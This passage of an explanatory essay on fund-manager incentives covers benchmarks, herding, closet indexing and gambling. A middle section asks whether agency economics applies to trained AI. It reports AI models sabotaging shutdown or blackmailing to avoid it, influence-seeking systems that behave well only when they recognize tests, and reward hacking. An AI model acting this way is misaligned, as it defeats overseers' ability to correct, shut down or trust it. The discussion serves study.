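where m is the stock's expected gain over its price and σ² is the variance of its payoff. If Δ and ψ are zero, this is the earlier formula. The new element is ψ/s. The manager bears the whole cost of the work but receives only part of the return, so a cost of 1 looks like a cost of 2 to a manager with a half share. The manager therefore holds less stock than the client would like. A larger s reduces this problem but exposes the manager to more risk, and the manager responds by cutting the position. The term b/s raises the position without adding to the manager's risk.

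The pull toward the index, which was only harmful in Admati and Pfleiderer's model, now offsets a reluctance to invest. Kashyap and colleagues prove that clients choose a total share between one half and one. Clients also choose a positive b if the extra return exceeds its cost or the supply of stock is large enough. The result depends on the extra return being partly random, because no benchmark can protect the manager from that risk. If the extra return carried no such risk, the client could get the ideal outcome by raising the manager's share to one and adjusting the fixed payment.

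When every client writes such a contract, managers buy more of the benchmark asset, which raises its price and lowers its expected return. Each manager then gains less from holding it but faces the same cost ψ, so each contract weakens the incentives in all the others. No client takes this into account, because no single client moves the price. A planner with no more information than the clients would choose a smaller s and b.

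The effect is strongest when nobody invests directly, because funds must then hold all the stock between them and no contract can make them hold more. The planner would split returns equally and drop the benchmark, while individual clients would still pay for incentives that cannot raise the funds' total holdings. In less extreme cases the planner keeps a benchmark. If managers, their clients and direct investors are equally numerous and every other parameter is 1, clients set s at 0.76 and b at 0.66, while the planner sets them at 0.71 and 0.47, which is a little over a quarter less benchmarking. Real managers get far smaller shares than these, which result from pairing each client with one equally risk-averse manager.

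Some evidence supports the link between benchmarks and prices. Kashyap and colleagues cite a study by Calomiris and coauthors, who found that emerging-market firms cut their cost of funds by about one percentage point by issuing bonds eligible for major indices. It is less clear whether a planner would want less benchmarking than clients choose. Sockin and Xiaolan also allow contracts to affect prices, but their managers have to pay for information, and their planner chooses more benchmarking than clients do. Kashyap and colleagues report that their own result still holds when managers pick stocks using superior information. It would not hold if contracts could specify a different payment for every state of the market.

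### Where the models part

In Admati and Pfleiderer's model, the manager can trade without limit and so can undo any incentive. Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter (2010), in *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, note that real investment guidelines often restrict asset classes, derivatives or tracking error. In their model, the contract sets both the fee and the portfolios the manager may choose. If the client can observe the manager's information but not the effort behind it, the best fee under their main assumptions is a share of the portfolio plus a share of its return over a benchmark. If the information is hidden too, the manager has a reason to understate it and trade timidly, so the client must add a reward for acting boldly on strong information. The paper connects this with practitioners' worries about closet indexers, who charge for active management but deliver something close to the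 index.

A benchmark can also help when the client and the manager tolerate different amounts of risk. In *Carrot and Stick*, Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (2022) also assume that the manager has private information, but they let the client choose the benchmark and the size of a symmetric fee, which falls for returns below the benchmark as much as it rises for returns above it. A client who tolerates more risk than the manager does best with a benchmark riskier than the portfolio the client would hold without the manager. The fee still distorts the manager's use of information, as Admati and Pfleiderer said, but for some pairs of client and manager, the client keeps at least 98 percent of the information's value. These calculations use a benchmark tailored to the client, and a standard index may do much worse.

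All of these models compare the manager with a fixed portfolio, but most actual bonuses depend on performance relative to rival funds, whose average return reflects the rivals' own effort.

In the portfolio formula, the pull toward the index costs the client most when the manager has valuable information that the index doesn't reflect. Accordingly, Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero find that the best symmetric fee shrinks as the manager's information advantage grows. When the manager knows little, the client loses little from the distortion but could also buy a much cheaper index fund.

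## The view that fund managers are a poor guide to trained AI

The models for and against benchmarks all describe a person who wants money, dislikes risk and understands the pay rule. Some AI researchers doubt that these models, or the fund data that go with them, are much of a guide to a machine shaped by training. Much of the argument goes back to a 2019 exchange between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson wanted to apply the evidence on human agents to AI, and he found it reassuring.

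### Christiano, Hanson and agency rents

Christiano feared that machine learning would make easily measured goals much easier to pursue than other goals. An AI can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. As people hand over more decisions to AI, companies might pursue profit by manipulating consumers, and police forces might reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. Christiano also feared that training would produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because good performance would win it more influence. It might stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation.

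Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, answered that these were agency problems, a kind of problem economists had studied at length without finding losses on anything like this scale. He distinguished agency rents from agency failure. An agency rent is what an agent earns beyond the minimum needed to get the job done, and it can arise when the principal and rival agents can't see everything the agent knows and does. Agency failure means the principal gets less of what they want, whether or not the agent earns a rent.

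Suppose a task succeeds 90 percent of the time if the agent works hard and 60 percent of the time otherwise. Hard work costs the agent the equivalent of $30, and the principal cannot fine the agent for failing. A principal who could observe effort would pay $30 for it. A principal who sees only the result has to offer a $100 bonus for success, because the extra 30 percentage points must be worth $30 to the agent. The agent then expects to receive $90 for $30 worth of effort, and the other $60 is a rent. If rival agents could pay up front for the job, they would bid the rent away.

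The principal gains by paying the bonus if success is worth $500 to them, but not if it is worth only $180. In the second case, the principal offers no bonus and accepts less effort. The agent earns no rent, but $30 of effort would have added $54 of value, and the lost net gain of $24 is an agency failure.

Hanson thinks both costs generally grow in proportion to the value of the work, so when agents do twice as much for us, we lose about twice as much to agency problems and still come out ahead. Agency is harder when there is noise, impatience, risk aversion or hidden information, and when agents are hard to replace or can coordinate. But economists have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume a perfectly rational agent, and the rents are still modest. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubted that the child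 would do better with stupid ones. He argued that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has the burden of showing why.

Christiano replied in the comments that in these models the principal is perfectly rational too. The principal in the example knows the odds and can decline to offer the bonus, so offering it can never make her worse off on average. In a model of this kind, a principal can regret delegating only because of bad luck. Christiano also changed the story of the monarch so that the child suffers when the king next door gets smarter advisers, because keeping up then means leaving more and more to advisers the child can't understand.

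*And the AI Would Have Got Away with It Too, If...* (Armstrong, 2019) pointed to real child monarchs. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed him, and the chief administrator of ten-year-old King Athitayawong of Ayutthaya removed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study agents where strong institutions punish the worst abuses, and that Hanson's conclusion depends on those institutions also restraining powerful AI. One commenter objected that Armstrong had picked out the failures. The examples would show that a gap in ability is dangerous only if children lost their thrones more often than adult rulers did, and nobody in the exchange had those figures.

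### What the economic models leave out

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us about AI Risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents. He said it didn't, because AI systems might earn ordinary rents while people became richer in absolute terms, much as Americans gain when China grows. He saw the danger in what the systems might later do with their accumulated influence, especially in a conflict with humans. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an agent who buys a gun with her earnings and later shoots the principal. The harm is terrible but isn't an agency rent, and agency models do not cover how agents use what they earn.

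Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a very capable system pursues a simple goal by catastrophic means its designers never thought of. The harm occurs during the delegated task, so agency theory ought to apply, but nearly all its models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson put a hypothetical case to the economist Daniel Garrett. A principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, believing that the agent can do so only by storing carbon. If a chemical reaction that kills everyone would also work, she has unknowingly offered a reward for causing it. Garrett suggested that economists may give such cases little attention because the conclusion follows so directly. Economists' models therefore can't be evidence that such cases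 are rare.

The models have three other limitations. First, few of them have a principal who is less rational than the agent. Carlier and Davidson found only two such papers after an extensive search and conversations with contract theorists, though Hanson had said that such models exist and do not show huge added rents. Second, small changes in the assumptions alter the results, so there can be no general answer to how large AI agency rents will be. Third, most models assume that courts enforce contracts perfectly. Carlier and Davidson worry less about this assumption, because they expect people to stop using AI systems that they cannot hold to an agreement. But people would have to notice the problem while they could still stop, and Christiano doubts that they would.

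Hanson replied under the post that critics make the same complaint about every kind of economic theory, since every theory's conclusions are sensitive to unproven assumptions. He added that ordinary working relationships are full of actions the principal didn't foresee, so if models without them missed much, economists would have good reason to include them. The authors answered that they weren't dismissing economics. They thought that existing models describe different situations, but that new ones could help estimate the rents of AI agents. They also said that economists they had consulted thought models of unforeseen actions yield little beyond their assumptions. Hanson responded that supply and demand is useful even though its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions too.

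Hanson is right that sensitivity to assumptions doesn't by itself discredit a theory. But he claimed that making an agent more intelligent does little harm, and almost nobody had modeled that case.

These objections apply less to fund data than to the theory. Many fund investors know far less than the manager and could not list the ways to make a return look better than it is, so the data include harm that clients failed to foresee, provided that somebody later discovered it. But managers are about as intelligent as their clients and work under courts, regulators and boards. Evidence of how they distort their work under those conditions cannot show what happens when an agent is far more capable than anyone supervising it.

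### Pay and training

Even a model no more intelligent than a fund manager responds to its score differently. Economists usually take an agent's goals as given and look for incentives that account for them. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) see a more fundamental question in AI alignment: how to give the agent suitable goals in the first place.

A manager facing a pay rule w chooses effort e to maximize u(w, e), and a bonus leaves the function u as it was. Training changes the model's parameters, θ, and so changes how the model chooses. With one model in place of the paper's two, *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the developer's problem as choosing rewards r to maximize

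W(θ*(r))

where θ*(r) stands for the parameters that training on those rewards produces, and W is the value to the developer of the resulting behavior. The developer cares about the rewards only because of the behavior they leave behind.

A fund manager may change behavior as soon as an employer cancels a bonus, but a model carries on as before when its developer stops scoring it, because its parameters stay the same. A manager can also respond to a new bonus before anyone has earned it, whereas a model responds to news of an incentive only if its earlier training has made it do so. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested this in 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62), although an experiment this small could miss a modest effect. Changing the resources allocated to the models raised success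 on the hardest kind of task from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. This is weak evidence of motivation, since more computation can improve a model's results even if it has no motivation.

Training can also change behavior far from the task that earned the reward. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Nobody expects a badly designed bonus to change a fund manager's behavior so far outside the job. Hadfield and Koh accept that language models often make choices like those of the agents in economics textbooks, but warn against simply relabeling the people in economic models as AI.

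Korinek and Balwit think the two problems are equivalent at a deeper level. A principal uses incentives when she can't reprogram the agent, but people do sometimes reprogram one another, as parents and military leaders try to do. A manager whose employer has promoted him for twenty years for staying close to the index may well come to believe in doing so.

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is generally not what a trained system tries to get. A trainer might press a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action. Those computations were about trash, so the robot becomes inclined to tidy up. Even if it later learns what the button does, on Turner's account it has no reason to seize the button, because its training never strengthened thoughts about buttons. If it foresees that pressing the button would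 make it care only about pressing, it has a reason not to, because it already cares about trash.

Turner disputes the usual reply that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce a system that wants reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the goal in every training task is also the only red object, the system could just as well learn to pursue red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue other things. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward.

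The argument shows that reward can shape a system without making it want reward, but some trained systems may still want it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner later conceded that he had overlooked that language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Only experiments can settle how often that happens.

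A model can distort its work without wanting reward. The program that recognizes its test inputs gets the same +0.75 as a real solution, regardless of what the model wants. Turner's argument is a reason not to picture a model as an ambitious employee, but the multitask problem remains.

### Six differences between managers and models

A trained model earns no salary, so it lacks the fund manager's most familiar motive for pursuing the metric. In this respect, the fund evidence overstates the risk. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) treats AI agents as maximizing their payment minus their costs, but acknowledges that this partly conflates them with the companies that provide them. Those companies have ordinary commercial motives. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) imagines a shopping agent that finds an item for $425 but picks a $450 offer because its provider has a deal with the seller. The provider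 resembles a fund's adviser, and evidence about advisers may apply to it directly.

Because AI systems earn no wages, changing how they are paid isn't available as a remedy either, so the evidence on better pay contracts is too hopeful when applied to them. A flat salary stops the test from distorting a teacher's work, but the equivalent in training is to give every attempt the same score. R − b, the reward minus the baseline, is then zero, and the model learns nothing. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests paying AI systems through named people, who would promise to spend the money as the systems request. The company's contract would be with those people, and no court could enforce their promise to the AI. Payment would also work only on a model already disposed to respond to it.

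Fund managers fear dismissal because they would lose their livelihood. A model has no livelihood, so evidence of managers playing safe to keep their jobs probably overstates the problem for AI, unless training has produced something like a wish to continue. Hadfield and Koh mention tests in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and a model from Anthropic tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. The power to dismiss also protects the principal, and a developer can withdraw a model about as easily as an investor can leave a fund, as long as few people depend on it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating to 100 billion AI "employees" and eventually finding that they couldn't reverse it. The evidence from funds would greatly understate the risk from a system on that scale.

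Concern for reputation restrains fund managers but also tempts them to copy one another. In Holmström's formula, the incentive from reputation disappears if future pay is worth nothing to the agent. A model that gains nothing from a good reputation therefore lacks this incentive, although its provider has it. Judging such a model by fund managers would make us too optimistic about its behavior in situations the contract doesn't cover, and would overstate the risk of herding. Su proposes giving long-lived AI agents a record of tenure and performance that determines their future resources. If the agents responded to this incentive, they might also have a reason to avoid any task that could damage their record.

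Copying a model is cheap, while training another good manager takes years. Carlier and Davidson note that competition among AI agents might therefore keep rents low, which would make the fund evidence too pessimistic. But copies also share their faults, so the fund evidence understates the risk of all the agents failing together. If each of 100 managers independently has a 5 percent chance of some hidden fault, about five will have it, and there is practically no chance that all of them do. If 100 copies of a model with the same 5 percent chance do the work instead, there is a 5 percent chance that every copy is faulty, and comparing the copies with each other will not reveal the fault.

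In principle, the fund evidence is too pessimistic about trained AI, because a developer can record every number that a model computes and could use that record to find out why the model made a choice. An investor has to guess a manager's reasons from holdings and returns. In practice, the developer's advantage depends on how well researchers can interpret the numbers. Hadfield and Koh describe the workings of neural networks as still largely mysterious. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an AI's goals as complex generalizations from its training data, rewards, prompts and environment, and concludes that no human will know them precisely.

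Testing gives developers a larger advantage. Suppose a manager's true alpha is one percentage point a year, and luck moves the yearly figure by a standard deviation of five points. An investor would need about 100 years of returns for the average to be two standard errors above zero. A developer can run a model 300 times on similar tasks, and if the model cheats independently in one run out of a hundred, the developer has a 95 percent chance of seeing it cheat at least once. Someone reasoning from funds would therefore underestimate how quickly a principal can learn what an agent does. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, relies on this kind of advantage when he argues that owners who heavily test and monitor a powerful AI are unlikely to miss a radical change in its goals.

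But a model with 300 clean runs could still cheat in nearly one run out of a hundred. If people used it a million times a day, that would mean almost 10,000 cases a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Christiano's influence-seeking system would behave well whenever it recognized a test, so it would pass another 300 tests of the same kind just as easily.

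## Do fund managers protect their careers at their clients' expense?

Holmström's cautious manager protects his reputation by avoiding investments that would test it. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that a manager can also protect his reputation by copying someone else's choice, even when he has good private information against it. To find out whether fund managers do this at their clients' expense, researchers need to know why managers lose their jobs, how they invest when their jobs are at risk, and how much clients lose as a result. Clients' losses have been the hardest to measure.

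### Why dissent can look like a lack of ability

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers, A and B, decide one after the other whether to make the same kind of investment. Each receives a private signal, good or bad, about whether it will pay off. An able manager's signal is informative and a less able manager's is noise, but neither manager knows which kind they are. Employers watch both decisions, see how the investment turns out, and revise their opinion of each manager. The managers care only about this opinion. The model also assumes able managers' signals are correlated, so two able managers tend to receive the same signal, even when it is wrong. A less able manager's signal matches a colleague's only by chance.

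Suppose half of all managers are able. An able manager's signal is right 80 percent of the time, a less able manager's is right half of the time, and two able managers always receive the same signal. The investment has an even chance of paying off. Manager A gets a bad signal and declines to invest, and then manager B gets a good signal. The two signals cancel out, so B thinks the odds are still even.

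If B invests, employers can tell that the two managers' signals disagreed, so at most one of them is able. The employers' estimate of the chance that B is able starts at 50 percent. It rises to 53 percent if the investment pays off and falls to 13 percent if it fails, for an average of 33 percent. If B declines and employers take this as a sign of a bad signal, the average is 56 percent. Even if both managers decline and the investment then pays off, the estimate is still 46 percent, so a shared mistake hurts B's reputation much less than a mistake B makes alone. B therefore declines. Once employers realize that any manager in B's position would decline, they learn nothing from the decision and their estimate stays at 50 percent, which is still better for B than 33 percent.

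If success would earn the client $3 million and failure would cost the client $2 million, A was right to decline on a bad signal alone, but B has passed up an investment with an expected gain to the client of $500,000.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required correlated signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this is true only in a special case, which in a symmetric example like this one means exactly even odds at the start. If the signals are instead independent and the investment has a 60 percent chance of paying off, B can have a reason to herd. A gets a good signal and invests, and B gets a bad one. The signals cancel again, so B is back to 60 percent. If employers take each decision at face value, B can expect them to put the chance that B is a good manager at 48 percent on average after investing and 42 percent after declining, because a good signal is more likely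 to prove right. B therefore follows A. If success earns $1 million and failure costs $2 million, the client loses $200,000 on average. Herding is therefore possible even if good managers don't share the same mistakes, and it would be hard to establish from data that they do.

### Which managers lose their jobs

Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 managers who were running a US growth or growth-and-income fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. This gave them 1,320 observations, each covering one manager at one fund for one year. They counted managers as terminated if they left the fund and then ran either less money or no fund in the database. That happened in 15.5 percent of cases. The count must include some people who left by choice, but the 98 who disappeared from the database had trailed similar funds by an average of 2.5 points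 in their last year, and only four were over 60.

A return ten points lower raised the risk of termination by about 7 percentage points for a manager of average age (44) and by 14 points for one ten years younger. Gains and losses also had unequal effects on that risk. The table gives the estimated change in termination risk, in percentage points, for each extra point of alpha.

| Manager's age | When alpha is below zero | When alpha is above zero |
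|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | −1.72 | −0.32 |
| 45 or over | −0.23 | −0.40 |

Now suppose that a manager with an alpha of zero considers a bet that has a 60 percent chance of adding ten points to the fund's return and a 40 percent chance of taking ten away. On average it is worth two points to the client. The average change in termination risk is

- for a younger manager: 0.6 × (−3.2) + 0.4 × 17.2 = +5.0 points
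- for an older manager: 0.6 × (−4.0) + 0.4 × 2.3 = −1.5 points

The client gains on average from any such bet with better than even odds, but a younger manager needs an 84 percent chance of success for the bet not to increase the risk of losing the job. For an older manager the threshold is 37 percent, so an older manager might become safer by taking bets that lose the client money on average. The 37 percent figure is uncertain because the two slopes for older managers are not statistically distinguishable.

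The calculation also approximates a curve with two straight lines that meet at zero, and ten points is a large move when the standard deviation of alpha was seven. The calculation applies best to managers close to zero. For a younger manager who is already ten points behind, the steep slope applies whether the bet wins or loses, so the same bet would reduce the danger by about 3.4 points.

Chevalier and Ellison suggest that this pattern arises because employers are learning how able each manager is, so each new result matters less as the record grows, as in Holmström's model. Managers who have lasted a long time have also usually shown that they are good enough to keep. But older managers may instead be entrenched, meaning hard to remove for reasons unrelated to ability. Once Chevalier and Ellison controlled for age, length of service at the fund made no difference. This is slight evidence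 against entrenchment at a particular fund, though the service records were unreliable.

Fund companies might also dismiss managers mainly to please investors. When a fund had a poor year, replacing its manager appeared to cut the resulting outflow of money by almost half. That gives a company good reason to replace a manager even if it doubts that anyone can pick stocks.

All three explanations give a young manager the same reason for caution. Which one is right matters more for deciding what to do about that caution. If employers are learning which managers are weak, dismissals help clients by removing those managers, and excessive caution is a side effect. If companies are dismissing managers for show, the caution hurts clients and they get nothing in return.

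Results and careers were also linked outside the early 1990s. In *Performance Isn't Everything*, Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche (2020) found that returns and flows largely determined managers' careers. They also found that, other things being equal, women were less likely than men to be promoted and had shorter tenures.

### The penalty for an unusual portfolio

Employers seem to judge how managers invest as well as the returns they earn. Chevalier and Ellison measured how far each fund's mix of ten industry sectors was from the average for funds of its type. For a 35-year-old manager whose fund trailed the market, a one-standard-deviation increase in that difference raised the risk of termination by 4.5 percentage points, on top of the effect of the poor return. When the fund beat the market, the estimate was 2.0 points, which could be chance. For a 45-year-old, the two estimates were 2.7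 and 0.4 points. An unusual level of stock-specific risk (movement in a fund's return that the market doesn't explain) added 5.5 points for a 35-year-old who trailed the market.

Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, was in the news at the time. In 1995 he beat 80 percent of growth funds, but the press criticized him for holding so many technology stocks. He moved heavily into cash and bonds, fell behind the market in 1996, and left. The *New York Times* concluded that the trouble was "not his underperformance, but how he did it".

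A 35-year-old who beat the market with an unusual choice of sectors was also 1.9 points more likely to be promoted to a job managing more money, which roughly cancels the 2.0-point rise in termination risk. For those who failed to beat the market, no comparable increase in promotions offset the 4.5-point rise in termination risk. The data contain only 38 promotions, so these estimates are rough.

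Younger managers did invest more conventionally. A manager ten years younger than average took about 7 percent less stock-specific risk. That manager's fund also had sector weights and a beta that were each about 11 percent closer to the average for similar funds, and its level of stock-specific risk was 12 percent closer. These differences are modest. The gap in sector weights is about a fifth of a standard deviation. For a 35-year-old who trailed the market, the estimates above imply that a gap of this size would lower the risk of termination by less than one percentage point.

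The incentives also conflict to some extent. A manager can avoid stock-specific risk by moving toward the market index, but resembling other managers means taking about as much of that risk as they do, which averaged 4.7 percentage points a year in this sample.

A client might not object to any of this. Managers with short records may rightly distrust their own signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish reputational herding from statistical herding, in which people investing their own money ignore a private signal because earlier investors' decisions outweigh it. A young manager who follows the crowd for that reason is doing what the client would want. Employers may also have a good reason to penalize unusual portfolios. A fund company that sells a growth fund has more or less promised investors a certain style, and those who planned their other savings around it can reasonably object if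 the manager buys bonds.

Some evidence counts against the idea that younger managers simply know less. Chevalier and Ellison mention fairly weak findings from their other work that younger managers may earn better returns than older ones, perhaps because they work harder. But managers who are cautious for good reason would hold much the same portfolio as managers protecting their careers, so comparing managers by age can't show which motive explains the caution. The comparison is evidence against a rival theory by Prendergast and Stole, in which young managers who know how good their information is take overly bold positions to advertise it.

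### What herding costs clients

Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, tested whether funds that herd earn lower returns. For each of 2,255 US equity funds between 1990 and 2009, they measured how closely the fund's trades followed the trades that all institutions had made in the previous quarter. They controlled for each stock's size, valuation and recent return, so that funds with the same style would not appear to be copying each other. They averaged the results over each fund's history, giving recent quarters more weight.

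The 10% of funds that herded most earned 2.28 percentage points a year less than the 10% that went most strongly against the crowd. Risk-adjusted gaps ranged from 1.68 to 2.52 points, depending on the method.

Most of this gap probably reflects differences in ability. Jiang and Verardo looked separately at stocks that institutions had barely traded, where managers had little crowd to follow. Even among these stocks, those favored by funds that usually went against the crowd beat those favored by herding funds by 0.38 percentage points a month after adjusting for risk. If herding managers are weaker stock pickers, making them go against the crowd would not earn their clients another 2.28 points.

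Comparing returns before and after fees shows more clearly what these clients lost. Before fees, the funds that herded most came within 0.03 percentage points a month of the return expected for their risk. After fees, they fell short by 0.14 points a month, or about 1.7 points a year. Most of that shortfall was fees for active management that had added nothing. The funds that herded least roughly earned back their fees, so even their clients did little better than expected for the risk.

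Herding was associated with safer jobs among less experienced managers. The strongest herders in this group had an estimated 5.1 percent chance of disappearing from the data in a given quarter, compared with 7.4 percent for the strongest dissenters. Among experienced managers, the figures were 4.0 and 4.4 percent. As in Chevalier and Ellison's data, the less experienced managers herded more. But career stage is a poor guide to whether a manager herds, because a difference of one standard deviation in experience was associated with a difference of only about 0.14 points in the herding measure, which had a standard deviation of about seven points among all funds.

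Career stage matters more for what herding indicates about performance. Among managers who were newest to their funds, the strongest herders trailed the strongest dissenters by 0.22 points a month after adjustment for risk. Among those with the longest tenure, the gap was 0.04 points, which could easily be chance. Jiang and Verardo infer that a new manager who goes against the crowd probably has good reason to be confident, since a mistake would do so much damage to the manager's career. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) describes a related possibility, in which managers with good reputations pay to gather private information while those with poor reputations herd. In that case, a herding manager's clients may be paying for research that the manager doesn't do.

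### When job risk outweighs pay

Fear of losing a job and hope of a bonus can push a fund manager in opposite directions. Investors send most of their new money to the top performers, so a manager who is behind in June may want to gamble on catching up by December. But a manager who gambles and loses may lose the job too. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, predicted that hope of a bonus would be the stronger motive in a rising market, when investors put in a lot of new money and jobs are plentiful. They expected fear of dismissal to be stronger in a falling market, when a top ranking attracts little money, companies close weak funds, and a dismissed manager may struggle to find another job.

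Kempf and colleagues tested this on 18,924 yearly observations of US funds from 1980 to 2003. A fund's return can become more volatile without any decision by its manager, because the stocks it already holds become more volatile. They therefore took each fund's holdings in the second half of the year and calculated how risky those holdings would have been given the stocks' volatility in the first half. They compared the result with the fund's risk in the first half to estimate how much risk the manager had meant to add or remove.

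In the seven years when the market was down at midyear, the best-ranked managers raised their funds' volatility by 1.6 percentage points more than the worst-ranked did, a difference of about a tenth of the average fund's volatility. In the other years, the managers who were behind raised risk more. The results were significant in the predicted direction in 17 of the 24 years and in the opposite direction in one. When Kempf and colleagues pooled all the years, the two effects canceled and ranking appeared to have no influence, which may explain why earlier studies had disagreed.

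A client's best level of risk doesn't depend on where the manager ranked in June, so these changes look like a distortion. But the market's return is only a proxy for job risk, and the changes may have a simpler explanation. Funds that lead in a falling market tend to be those that took the least risk. If every fund later drifted back toward its usual level, the leaders would add risk and the laggards would cut it, even if no manager feared losing their job. The result holds after allowing for managers who were correcting risk they had never intended to take, which answers part of this objection.

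The pattern may also not hold for managers with extreme performance. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* found a roughly U-shaped relationship between performance and changes in risk in a large sample of managers. Those far ahead of their peers and those far behind were both more likely to increase relative risk. For a given record, managers took less relative risk when their jobs were less secure. This fits the slopes in Chevalier and Ellison's data, where a young manager near zero has the strongest reason for caution and one already far behind has much less reason.

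### Closet indexing

Managers can also play safe by closet indexing, which means charging for active management while staying close to the benchmark. Tracking error alone does not identify it, because a fund with many well-diversified bets can also have returns close to the index. *Is Your Fund Manager Active Enough?*, from Mendoza College of Business, quotes the finance professor Martijn Cremers recalling that to tell the two apart, "you really have to look under the hood".

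Cremers and Petajisto (2009), in *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?*, did so with a measure called active share, the part of a fund's holdings that differs from its benchmark:

active share = ½ × Σ |fund's weight in a stock − index's weight in it|

The sum is halved because every holding above its index weight requires an equal amount below index weight elsewhere. Active share runs from zero for a fund that copies the index exactly to 100 percent for a fund that holds nothing in the index. In the earlier portfolio formula example, benchmark pay led the manager to put 75 percent of the fund into the benchmark's only stock, which gives an active share of 25 percent.

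Petajisto (2013), in *Active Share and Mutual Fund Performance*, sorted funds by active share and tracking error, using data that end in 2009. Petajisto reports that closet indexers held about one-third of all mutual fund assets and largely matched their benchmarks before fees, so they fell behind after fees. *Do Mutual Fund Investors Get What They Pay For?*, a law article on closet indexers, adds that they do considerably worse on average than much cheaper index funds.

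The fee buys less active management than it appears to. Suppose a fund has an active share of 40 percent, meaning that 40 percent of its portfolio differs from the index. If it charges 0.64 percent a year, the average for active equity funds in 2025, and an index fund charges 0.05 percent, the client pays an extra 0.59 points. Only the 40 percent that differs from the index can earn this back, so it must beat the index holdings it replaces by about 1.5 points a year for the client to break even.

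Cremers and Petajisto found that the funds with the highest active share beat their benchmarks even after expenses. As with herding, this may be because able managers are more willing to depart from the benchmark. If so, a closet indexer's clients would gain little from the same manager becoming bolder and would do better to move to an index fund.

Fear of losing their jobs is one plausible cause of managers' closet indexing, which has been most common when markets were volatile and recent returns poor. Kempf and colleagues expect managers to worry most about their jobs at those times. But the advisory firm also has a reason to stay close to the index, since its fee depends on keeping the assets it already manages. Limits on tracking error could also explain the timing. If stocks become twice as volatile, a manager who must keep tracking error below a fixed limit may have to halve the fund's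 deviations from the index, even if their job is secure.

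## Do funds improve the score without improving the investment?

A closet indexer avoids falling behind by staying close to the benchmark. A fund that has already fallen behind needs its figures to improve, and better investing is only one way to improve them. The manager can gamble on a recovery before the year ends, or the fund company can change the index or category against which investors judge the return. (Managers also engage in window dressing, which means buying recent winners just before they publish their holdings, and portfolio pumping, which means bidding up stocks they own at the end of a quarter.)

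### Why a gamble can pay

Investors reward a very good year more than they punish a bad one, so an adviser can gain from a bet that is worth nothing to the client. Suppose a fund attracts new money equal to 3 percent of its assets for each percentage point by which it beats its rivals, but loses only 0.4 percent for each point by which it trails them. A $1 billion fund is five points behind in July. If it keeps pace with its rivals for the rest of the year, it finishes five points behind and loses 2 percent of its assets to withdrawals.

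Now suppose the manager makes a bet with even odds of gaining or losing ten points. The fund finishes either five points ahead, with an inflow of 15 percent, or fifteen points behind, with an outflow of 6 percent. The average is an inflow of 4.5 percent. The client's expected return hasn't changed, but the adviser can expect $65 million more in assets, which would bring in $390,000 a year at a fee of 0.6 percent.

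A fund five points ahead would gain exactly as much from the same bet, because it could finish fifteen points ahead and take in 45 percent. Convex flows alone therefore don't imply that laggards gamble more than leaders. Something must also make the leaders cautious. In strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, the finance professors Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe a typical bonus that reaches its maximum in the top quarter of the rankings, so a manager in that quarter can only lose by gambling. In *Offsetting the Incentives*, Basak, Pavlova and Shapiro derive similar caution from flows that depend on performance relative to an index. In their model, a manager who is far enough ahead late in the year copies the index closely. Ma and colleagues note in their survey that a manager who is behind may gamble by taking less risk as well as more. For example,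 a fund that moves into cash will overtake its rivals if the market falls.

Fear of dismissal can discourage a lagging manager from taking the bet. The estimates here treat the five-point deficit as alpha and use the termination risks that Chevalier and Ellison estimated for managers in the early 1990s. For a manager under 45, the bet lowers the risk of losing the job by 10.2 percentage points if it succeeds and raises it by 17.2 points if it fails, for an average increase of 3.5 points. The young manager therefore has good reason to refuse a bet that the adviser wants. For a manager of 45 or over, the average risk falls by 0.4 points, so there is little conflict. Kempf and colleagues found that which pressure is stronger can also vary with the market.

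### The dispute over mid-year gambling

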